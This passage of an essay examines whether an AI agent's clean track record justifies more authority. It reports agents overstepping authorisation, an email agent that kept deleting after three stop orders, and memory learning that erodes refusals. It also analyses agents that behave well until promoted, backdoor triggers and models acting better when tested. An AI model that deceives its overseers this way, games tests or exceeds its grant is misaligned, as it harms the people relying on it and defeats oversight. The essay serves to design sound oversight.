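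An engineer reviewed every change, which further weakens the coding agent's record as evidence. If the engineer caught 90% of the harmful errors, the agent made ten times as many as the log shows, and the upper limit on its own failure rate is about 6%. At that rate, skipping a $2 review saves money only if a failure costs less than about $33. The company can largely fix this problem by counting every rejected change as a failure. Thirty rejections in 500 sessions would give the agent an observed failure rate of 6%, and the upper limit would be higher. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether business agents are ready for deployment, calculates a confidence limit only from the cases an agent handles alone and treats the success rate of human review as a separate assumption.

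### How consistently agents behave

Researchers usually test how much one success proves by repeating the same task. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output.

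Rabanser and colleagues scored an agent on each task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. The average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency, and it was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

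The agents' accuracy rose much faster over 24 months than their overall reliability, which improved only slightly. The reliability measure combined consistency, robustness and how well the agents' stated confidence matched their results. Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, and their confidence matched their results more closely. But many still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The study covers two benchmarks with one harness for each, and a language model judged the violations, so the results can't be used as a failure rate for any particular company's agent.

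Inconsistency can make an agent's track record more informative, but it also makes failures harder to manage. If an agent fails at random, even repeated runs of the same task help to estimate its failure rate. If it always fails on the same inputs, repeating a task it has passed adds nothing, and only new tasks can reveal the fault. An operator therefore needs to know whether a log of 500 sessions contains 500 different tasks or the same ten tasks repeated. Consistent failures are easier to manage once found, because the operator can send those tasks to a person.

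Rabanser and colleagues leave rule violations out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have a good average. They also argue that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but not when its output takes effect immediately.

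### Failures too rare to test for

For the worst failures, collecting a longer record stops being practical. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They showed that if an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* is:

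*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running without failure for as long again. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of lasting another billion. By the same calculation, the coding agent would have a 50% chance of completing its next 500 sessions cleanly and a 95% chance of completing the next 26.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less over time. In the testing of one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose almost fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly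 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that, where possible, people should design the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. The company that first sends each release to 1% of its customers is following the same approach.

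*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles by then. If driverless cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100-car fleet.

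Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could be enough to show an acceptable rate of injuries or crashes. Similarly, an operator of AI agents can learn from a few thousand sessions how often an agent breaks a test, but not how often it will destroy a company's data and backups together.

### Evidence from before the record began

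Strigini (2021) replied that RAND's result was "not news" and that assessors have to take into account what they knew before the first test drive. They can do this with Bayesian statistics, starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it as results arrive. But few people can justify a probability for every possible rate, and a convenient guess can determine the answer.

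*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, need a single number, the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, its failure rate is some unknown *q*. After *n* clean trials, the probability of *m* more is at least the lowest value, over all possible *q*, of:

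[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

The worst case is an intermediate *q*, because a system with a very high *q* would probably have failed already, and one with a very low *q* would probably survive the next trials too.

If the assessor is 90% sure that there is no such fault, then after 500 clean sessions the chance that the next 2,500 will also be clean is at least 94%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no useful knowledge, would put the chance at 17%. The table converts results from Bishop and colleagues into sessions, for an agent that has had 500 clean ones.

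| Further clean sessions wanted, with 95% confidence | Confidence needed beforehand that the agent has no relevant fault |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 82% |
| 2,500 | 92% |
| 50,000 | 95% |

In the first row, most of the assessor's final confidence comes from the record, but in the last row almost none does, so the assessor must already be about as confident as they want to become.

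For driverless cars, Bishop and colleagues report that prior evidence could cut the 275 million miles to 69 million. The assessor would need to be 90% confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than the target, and would have to justify that confidence. Driving 69 million miles would still take RAND's fleet more than three years.

Any such number is hard to justify for a language model. Bishop and colleagues think a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, could plausibly be free of faults, but they don't expect this of a complex system that relies on machine learning. An agent that passes a task on one run and fails it on the next clearly has faults. The method therefore suits the software around the agent better, such as a monitor that blocks every command outside a short list.

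An assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is probably below some small number, but the remaining doubt matters a great deal. In an example from Strigini (2025), someone who is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million uses, but thinks it might otherwise fail once in 100, should assume a rate of about 1 in 1,000. Clean operation gradually reduces that doubt. But in the cautious version of this approach that Bishop and colleagues describe, the predicted rate never falls below the number the assessor first claimed, however long the clean run. To support a lower rate, the assessor needs other evidence, such as more simulation or formal checks.

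The calculation assumes that the system and its work stay the same, although *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that carry some evidence across a software change. An agent that behaved well only until its promotion would also invalidate the calculation. In the version that starts from the probability that the system has no faults, a single mishap removes all the confidence built up so far, because it proves that a fault exists.

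Bishop and colleagues designed their method for introducing a system in stages, where each period of safe operation justifies a larger one. With a fixed fleet and 92% prior confidence, one safe year supports about five more. If the fleet starts from nothing and grows at a steady rate, the same year supports only about another year and a half, because more vehicles use up the allowance faster. Agents can multiply much faster than cars. A company that went from ten sessions a day to 1,000 would use up an allowance of 2,500 sessions in two and a half days. Authority granted on this kind of evidence should therefore expire after a set number of sessions rather than weeks.

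## Whether the record still describes the agent that acts

A limit calculated from 500 clean sessions applies only to the agent that ran them and the work it was doing. By session 501, that agent may have a new model, a longer memory or a different job. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, found that her agent's weeks of good behaviour no longer predicted how it would act once she gave it a bigger inbox.

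### A test inbox and a real one

Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their own accounts, and it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox too, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software running the agent compresses the earlier part, a process called compaction. In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

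The agent started clearing out old email. Yue told it three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. to stop, but it continued until she shut it down from its host computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them.

Yue called it a rookie mistake and blamed overconfidence after those weeks on the test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. If she is right that compaction was the cause, a longer trial wouldn't have helped, because a small inbox would never have triggered it. But the cause isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted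 every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, and may have missed one.

### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang treat the authorised agent as the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and the rest of its harness. They list six kinds of change that can make an earlier grant of authority out of date. The same changes can make a track record out of date, because it is evidence about the agent and the work before the change. The examples below apply their list to the coding agent.

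| Kind of change | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The provider replaces the model, or the agent saves a new rule in its memory. | Test the agent again, and let it continue only if the grant allows this kind of change. |
| Capability | A tool keeps its name but now calls a different remote service. | Work out again what the agent can affect, then reduce its authority or request a narrow new grant. |
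| Delegation | The agent hands part of the job to a second agent that runs on a cheaper model. | Give the second agent less authority and tie it to that part of the job. |
| Task phase | The agent finishes testing and starts deploying. | Tie permissions to the phase, with a separate condition for entering the next one. |
| Trust context | The agent saves advice from a stranger's bug report and follows it in later sessions. | Keep track of where saved text came from, and review it before high-impact actions. |
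| Enforcement | An engineer switches off the sandbox to speed up a slow build. | Block the agent until someone with higher authority approves the change. |

These kinds of change overlap. When an agent saves advice from a bug report, both its trust context and its control state change. A bug report that informs a single answer may not matter, but one that becomes a standing rule can influence every later session. The control state of Yue's agent seems to have changed without anyone intending it, when an instruction dropped out of the text the agent was working from.

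### Which changes a grant can survive

Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant include a *transition envelope*, a list of the kinds of change it may survive. The principal fixes the list when issuing the grant, and the monitor then applies one test:

grant still valid ⇔ every change observed since the grant was issued is on the list

If a change isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even when that action is well within the ceiling. Suppose the company's list covers new memory entries and routine tool updates but not a change of model. If the company swaps the model overnight, the agent can't run tests the next morning, although it ran them the day before. The ceiling limits what an agent can affect, and the envelope determines whether the agent is still close enough to the one the principal authorised.

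The principal has to decide which changes should cancel the agent's grant of authority. A system could take a digital fingerprint of the agent's entire state and cancel the grant whenever the fingerprint changed. Zhang and Zhang point out that this would reject many harmless changes, and an agent that saves notes as it works would lose its grant constantly. A system that canceled the grant only when the list of tools changed would miss a new model, a weakened sandbox or a move to deployment.

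Zhang and Zhang suggest measuring how often each kind of mistake happens by replaying the same tasks across controlled changes and counting both the harmless changes that suspend a grant and the unauthorised effects that get through. The envelope works only for changes the monitor can detect. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the monitor may have nothing to compare.

Even a perfect fingerprint can't establish that a testing record applies in deployment, because the same agent's mistakes can have different consequences there. Suppose the coding agent habitually reruns any command that fails. In testing, this takes a few seconds and probably helps it finish more tasks. In deployment, rerunning a half-finished release could apply the same change to the customer database twice. The agent had this habit in all 500 sessions, so its record of success in the log includes the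 habit's effects.

### Agents that change as they learn

Many agents save lessons from their work and consult them later. The sessions that build such an agent's record therefore also change the agent. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether these changes make agents less safe.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned, while its underlying model stayed the same. Researchers asked it to write harmful code before and after the three rounds. The share of these requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

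In another, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50, with no sign of the sudden, large drop in safety at round 60. Between those two tests, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. An operator who judged this agent by its ratings would have seen its record improve as its conduct got worse. This was one simulated agent, and ten queries are a coarse measure.

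Agents can also carry a fault from one job to another in tools they write for themselves. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that called for a new tool, such as unpacking an archive of files, and then a similar task where a carelessly written tool would be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, averaged over eight models. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent left out a check that the new task needed, even though the tool was sound.

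Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that harmless experience alone can lead agents to carry out more harmful requests. Their agents gathered experience only from ordinary web or household tasks and then faced harmful requests. On one set of browser tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 17% of the harmful requests without saved experience and 23% with it. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 37% to 50%. All seven models got worse on all three benchmarks, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a six-point rise in a single model.

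Saved experience also lengthens the text a model reads, which might by itself make the model less careful. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browser requests that agents carried out when they kept learning during the test.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
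|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length made little difference, so the loss of safety must come from the content of the experience. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because experience from successful tasks teaches an agent how to get things done but not when to stop. Giving GPT-4o more saved examples at a time made it less safe, and none of the models regained its original level of safety as it kept learning.

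Both teams found partial remedies. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. Adding examples of refusals to an agent's memory also made it safer, but it refused more harmless work.

These experiments used models released in 2024 and 2025 and mostly measured whether agents comply with harmful requests, which the coding agent may never receive. They don't show that an agent becomes careless at its ordinary work, where experience usually helps. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't treat 500 sessions of a learning agent as 500 trials of the same system. The operator could freeze the agent's memory before relying on its record, and could also run a fixed set of safety tests every few dozen sessions, which would reveal a decline that the ordinary log can't.

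### Finished tasks and exceeded authority

Even when an agent hasn't changed, its record may not show whether it stayed within its permissions. Most logs count finished tasks, and an agent can finish a task while doing something its principal never allowed.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured how often agents do more than the user authorised. They built 286 short tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In each task, nothing blocked the unauthorised action, and the agent could finish without it. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a coding error and consult a forum. In the run they describe, the agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The researchers ran every task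 with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the completion rate did not correlate with the rate of overstepping, so an operator could not have used a log of completed tasks to choose the combination most likely to stay within its authority. A log of harmful errors, like the one the coding agent's company keeps, would have omitted the 36.6% of oversteps that came from tasks where overstepping did no direct harm.

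The researchers chose situations in which agents were already known to overstep, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday work. The figure may also be too low for those situations, because the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified in advance.

A June 2026 test by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes found a similar gap in how agents handle private data (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 routine office and customer-service scenarios, with ten runs of each. In one scenario, the agent had to write public help articles using customer support records and an internal wiki. In the Korean institute's runs, Models A and B both met 100% of the criteria for doing the task correctly, but Model A met only 58.3% of the criteria for handling data safely,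 while Model B met 96.7%. If a company had replaced Model B with Model A, its record of correct articles would have looked the same, but customers' details would have started to appear on a public page.

An agent's reliability also depends on the software around the model, called the harness, so a company can't assume that the agent's record will still apply in a new one. The two institutes built their test systems separately and ran the same models through the same scenarios. On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, Model B completed 35 of 60 runs correctly and safely in Singapore's system but only 21 of 60 in Korea's. In the American study, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another.

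### What a new version should inherit

Companies replace models often, so they must often decide how far an old model's record applies to a new version. Models can differ greatly in how they treat limits. Scientific American reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models in 122 runs and identified 19 actions outside the intended scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

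*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether business agents check their authorisation, and found that some models were more cautious than others. In scenarios where the action was not authorised, agents did harm before they had gathered enough evidence in 32.8% of runs. Two models did so in only 7.2% and 9.7% of runs, and those two looked up the relevant policy before acting in 93% of runs. A clean record from one of these two would be a poor guide to how most of the other models behave.

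The simplest safe rule is to restart the record from zero with every new version, but this can throw away useful evidence. Two versions of a model often have much in common, and part of the record is about the systems around the model. If the company's sandbox has contained every command for a year, that is still evidence about the sandbox after the model changes, although a more capable model may try ways around it that the old one never did. A full reset also gives operators a reason to delay updates that make an agent safer, such as security fixes, because installing one would erase months of evidence. At ten sessions a day, an agent that gets a new model every six weeks would never reach 500 sessions before its record restarted.

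Some changes to an agent probably don't justify resetting its record. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. An operator could reasonably keep the record when reasoning effort changes, after checking its own agent, since the effect in individual combinations ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. There is much less support for keeping the record after a change of model or harness.

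An operator can also let a new version inherit part of a record. If each old session counted as a fifth of a new one, 500 clean sessions would count as 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3% instead of 0.6%. The fraction is hard to justify. One way is to give the new version the tasks from the old log in a sandbox and compare the two versions' actions, including the order in which they check and act. This takes hours instead of weeks. But the comparison can't show how the new version would handle work the old one never did, and a sandbox can change an agent's behaviour. In a flight-booking test by Baek and colleagues, an agent that couldn't open the booking site decided it was in a test environment, invented the reservation details and added the flights to the user's calendar.

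An old version's failures should probably count fully against the new version until someone has shown that the new version avoids them. If the old coding agent deleted a colleague's work, the company can recreate that session and see what the new version does. This rule treats good and bad evidence differently, but wrongly assuming that a fault is gone is usually worse than running one extra test.

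For the most consequential work, a developer may want to delay using a new model, however well its predecessor behaved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI models more capable. The main aim is to slow the use of AI to improve AI, but the rule also keeps a new model from immediately taking over its predecessor's role in that research. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Waiting produces no evidence by itself, so how much it adds to safety depends on what the developer tests in that time.

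## Whether a good record can be built to be exploited

Even when an agent and its work haven't changed, its record can mislead if someone made the agent behave well to win it more authority. Anyone who wanted to misuse the coding agent's access to production would have good reason to keep its first 500 sessions clean.

### What identical behaviour proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a record on the odds that an agent is reliable:

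odds after the record = odds before × P(record if reliable) / P(record if unreliable)

Suppose a reliable agent never makes a harmful error and a careless one makes an error in 1% of sessions. The careless agent has only a 0.66% chance of completing 500 sessions without an error, so a clean record of that length multiplies the odds that an agent is reliable rather than careless by about 152. A third kind of agent behaves exactly like the reliable one until it has enough authority to make misbehaving worthwhile. Until then, both are certain to produce a clean record, so the record doesn't change the odds that an agent is reliable rather than this third kind, whether it covers 500 sessions or 50,000.

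The table shows what happens if a company starts out 90% sure that its agent is reliable.

| Kind of agent | Probability before | Chance of 500 clean sessions | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Careless | 9% | 0.66% | 0.06% |
| Waiting for more authority | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

A good record nearly rules out carelessness, which is valuable. But because it eliminates most of the alternatives, it also slightly raises the probability that the agent is waiting for more authority before it misbehaves.

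An agent that behaves well while waiting to exploit its authority doesn't have to imitate a reliable agent perfectly. If it slipped in one session in 1,000, it would still have a 61% chance of a clean record over 500 sessions, so such a record would cut the odds that an agent is waiting by only about 40%. To tell the two apart, an operator needs evidence from situations in which they would act differently.

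### Small stakes as a test

In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They set the stakes of their relationship together, and each repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the most efficient outcomes, the stakes start small and grow. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and trustworthy ones can cooperate no matter how suspicious they were at first.

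Small stakes work as a test because some bad partners prefer a small gain now to a larger one later. A partner who is willing to wait will pass it. Suppose honest conduct earns an agent's seller 1 unit per period and the seller has a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a payment next period is worth 95% of the same payment now. The future is then worth:

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19

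Including the current period, honesty is worth 20 times one period's earnings, so a betrayal that ends the relationship pays only if it brings in more than that. A seller who earns $1,000 a week would pass up a theft of $15,000 but commit one of $25,000. Until the agent can reach more than $20,000, the seller earns more by keeping the record clean. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to $100,000, so a more patient seller behaves well for longer and then does more damage.

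The speed of promotion matters too. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, study a principal who sets the stakes alone, with the rewards of honesty and betrayal both growing in proportion. They note that if a manager raises the stakes quickly, a bad worker will delay shirking until the stakes are high. If one betrayal is worth *x* periods of honest work at the same stakes, and δ is the discount factor, their model implies that waiting another period pays when the stakes grow by more than a factor of:

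(1 − 1/*x*) / δ

If a betrayal is worth 30 honest periods and the discount factor is 0.95, this growth factor is about 1.0175. An operator who raised the stakes by more than 1.75% per period would give this bad actor a reason to delay the betrayal. At 1.75% per period, it would take about 265 periods to go from 1% of full authority to 100%.

Promotion schemes for agents raise the stakes in larger jumps. If a promotion multiplied the stakes by ten, the same actor would wait for it even if it were 64 periods away. The actor could easily wait out the Cloud Security Alliance's 14 weeks or AWS's 50 actions.

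Operators may also find it hard to keep to a slow schedule. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, every bad partner betrays in the first period, so anyone still cooperating in the second must be good, and the principal would like to go straight to full stakes. But if bad partners expected that, they would cooperate in the first period too. The test works only if the principal can commit to going slowly even after the evidence looks convincing. Similarly, if an operator tends to speed up promotions after a good month, that month is weaker evidence that the agent is reliable.

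### Fading reputations and discarded names

A bad actor could also cheat a little at a time. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) considers a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived ones. They can't see the long-lived player's actions, only outcomes that depend partly on luck. Some long-lived players always behave well, while others imitate them only when it benefits them to do so.

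Once observers are almost sure that an agent is careful, one bad outcome hardly changes their minds. Suppose an agent that cuts corners produces a visible fault in 10% of sessions and a careful one in 1%. After a single fault, an observer who was 50% sure that the agent is careful would be only 9% sure, but one who was 99.9% sure would still be 99% sure. An agent with a strong reputation can therefore cut corners with almost no damage to that reputation. But if it keeps doing so, the faults accumulate, and Cripps and his co-authors prove that observers will almost certainly learn eventually what kind of agent it is.

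This result is somewhat reassuring about steady cheating, although the proof doesn't establish how long the learning takes. It doesn't help against a single betrayal large enough to end the relationship, since observers learn the truth only after the damage. It also gives operators a reason to limit how far back a record goes, as AWS does, because a lifetime average would gradually stop responding to new faults.

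A player with a ruined reputation may be able to start again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) model an online community whose members are paired at random each period and can either cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, everyone can always cooperate, because members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period. If new names are free, a member can cheat and return as a newcomer. The community can protect itself by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting bad treatment until they have a good history. Friedman and Resnick prove that when members sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers.

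New names are especially easy to get for AI agents, since a seller can rename a program and list it again the same day. The seller in the earlier example would then lose almost nothing by betraying a customer. Theft would be profitable if it brought in more than the $1,000 the seller would have earned honestly that week. If every new agent had to spend 14 weeks on probation without earning anything, that threshold would rise to about $10,700. Probation can therefore deter theft even when it reveals nothing about the agent, because a seller who abandons an established name has to go without income while the new one is on probation.

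Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. A fee for each new name lets others trust newcomers immediately, but it shuts out people who can't afford it. A certificate provider could instead give each person one name per community, without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be to attach the record to the company that sells the agent, since a company can't replace itself as easily as it can rename a product.

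### The xz Utils maintainer

The best-documented case of someone building a good record and then exploiting it is the attack on xz Utils, a free data-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. One person, or perhaps several, carried it out under the name Jia Tan. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces Jia Tan's involvement with the project from the first email.

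In October 2021 Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, and more useful ones followed. Lasse Collin, who maintained the program as an unpaid hobby, accepted the first in February 2022. That spring, two other accounts complained on the mailing list that progress was too slow and the project needed a new maintainer. Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. In late June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

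Tan could add code directly by the end of 2022 and published a release in March 2023. In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran the software, and released it the next day. This was 28 months after the first patch and almost 14 months after Tan began adding code directly. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, found the backdoor in March, before it reached most users.

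Tan's early patches were just what an honest volunteer would have sent, so Collin couldn't use them to tell whether Tan was honest. The complaints on the mailing list were aimed at the other part of the test, Collin's willingness to go slowly. The attack would destroy Tan's reputation, but that didn't matter much to Tan because the reputation belonged to a name Tan could abandon.

The case also poses a problem for grant-only authority. The Intercept (2024) reports that co-maintainer status let Tan add code without anyone's approval. Duo quotes Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security company Socket, describing the attacker as "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish this". A system that checked only for a valid grant would have accepted the release. Always requiring a second person to approve releases, however good Tan's record was, would have given the project another chance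 to catch the backdoor. But the second person might still have missed it, because Tan hid the code in files that reviewers rarely read closely.

Tan's record took more than two years of skilled work, and AI agents can now build a similar one much faster. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun that proposed more than 100 code changes to open-source projects in two weeks. Several well-known projects accepted its work without being told that an AI had written it. The agent then emailed maintainers asking for paid work and cited the accepted changes as proof of its competence. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), Socket called this "reputation farming" and warned that it could be used to prepare attacks on important software.

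Socket found nothing malicious in the changes, and the agent may simply have been looking for work. Still, a count of accepted changes is weaker evidence of commitment when a program can produce them in an afternoon. Some maintainers have already begun to give less credit for contributions that take little effort. Neil (2026), who maintains open-source software, suspects that some people send AI-generated security reports for the credit, and sometimes declines to issue a public notice for minor flaws.

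### Who might be waiting

Jia Tan chose to wait, but an AI agent's good behaviour can be part of someone else's plan without the model planning anything. The seller in the earlier examples has an income and a future to protect, whereas the agent is paid nothing. A dishonest seller could supply a careful agent during the trial and replace it with a worse one after promotion, deliberately making the kind of change that often happens by accident. A company that runs agents for its customers could do the same.

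An outside attacker may not need to build a record, since it could hijack an agent that has already earned wide authority. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training might make it behave normally until a chosen phrase appears, so every session without the phrase would be clean. These attackers value honest work only as a disguise, so the loss of future earnings doesn't deter them. Such an attacker with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep waiting as long as the prize grew by more than about 5.3% per period.

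These differences affect which defences work. An operator can sue a known seller, demand a deposit or end a profitable contract, but none of these would have deterred whoever was behind the name Jia Tan. Limiting what the agent can reach works against all of these attackers, because it reduces what they can gain.

The model could also cause the difference by behaving better when it thinks someone is testing it. In a UK AI Security Institute report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) say that newer Anthropic models' better results may reflect greater awareness of being tested rather than better alignment. Even without a long-term plan, a model that acts more carefully whenever a situation looks like a test will have test results that overstate how carefully it acts elsewhere.

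Operators can respond by making tests hard to distinguish from real work, so that an agent can't behave well only when it's being tested. AWS's honeypots use this idea, but a decoy also has to be tempting enough. An agent or seller waiting for access to the payroll will ignore a planted $50 refund, and passing that test would reveal nothing about what it would do with the payroll. A better test would use a realistic payroll account that contains no money.

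### Errors and betrayals

Supporters of earned authority can reply that agents usually fail by making mistakes, and a good record is useful evidence that an agent is unlikely to make them. Experience with open-source software also offers some evidence that most contributors who earn trust don't abuse it. In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Corbet (2024) observes that critics once expected software open to anyone's contributions to be full of hostile code, but more than two decades of experience have shown otherwise.

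There is less evidence on AI agents. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude acted on the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic then searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result fits the view that serious failures are rare and that human mistakes contribute to them, but it doesn't show what share of agents' failures are honest errors. A search of past transcripts also can't identify an agent that has behaved well so far but would exploit its record later.

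Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's attacks in the institute's tests came from a drive to complete its assigned task, although they say the motive is hard to analyse. If so, the model chose a harmful action but wasn't building up trust for a later betrayal. A record can help with this kind of failure if it includes tasks that are hard to finish without breaking the rules, since easy tasks would give the model little reason to break them.

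In the first example, the 500 clean sessions reduce the chance that carelessness will cause a harmful error in the next session from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 150,000. That is a strong reason for the company to stop reviewing routine work. But it should still assume a 1.1% chance that the agent is waiting for more authority before betraying it. The expected loss from a betrayal is about $110 if the agent could do $10,000 of damage, and about $11,000 if it could do $1 million. Another 5,000 clean sessions would barely change these expected losses.

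The 1% starting figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for AI agents. A company might reasonably choose a much lower figure for an agent from an established supplier that would be liable for the damage, and a higher one for an agent from an anonymous account. The company can lower the figure further by inspecting how the supplier trains and updates the model.

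## How well permissions and approvals work in practice

An operator who ignores an agent's past record doesn't have to worry that it is behaving well only to gain more authority. But under grant-only authority, someone has to read each request and refuse the bad ones, and people do this badly when requests are frequent. Software can do much of the checking, but the operator then has to decide how far to trust the software.

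### What people approve

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This may be partly because plans are easier to understand than commands, but users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger.

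The Cloud Security Alliance sets a 95% accuracy threshold for Junior agents, measured by the share of their recommendations that reviewers accept. Reviewers who approve 97% of whatever they see would therefore pass an agent whether or not its recommendations were good.

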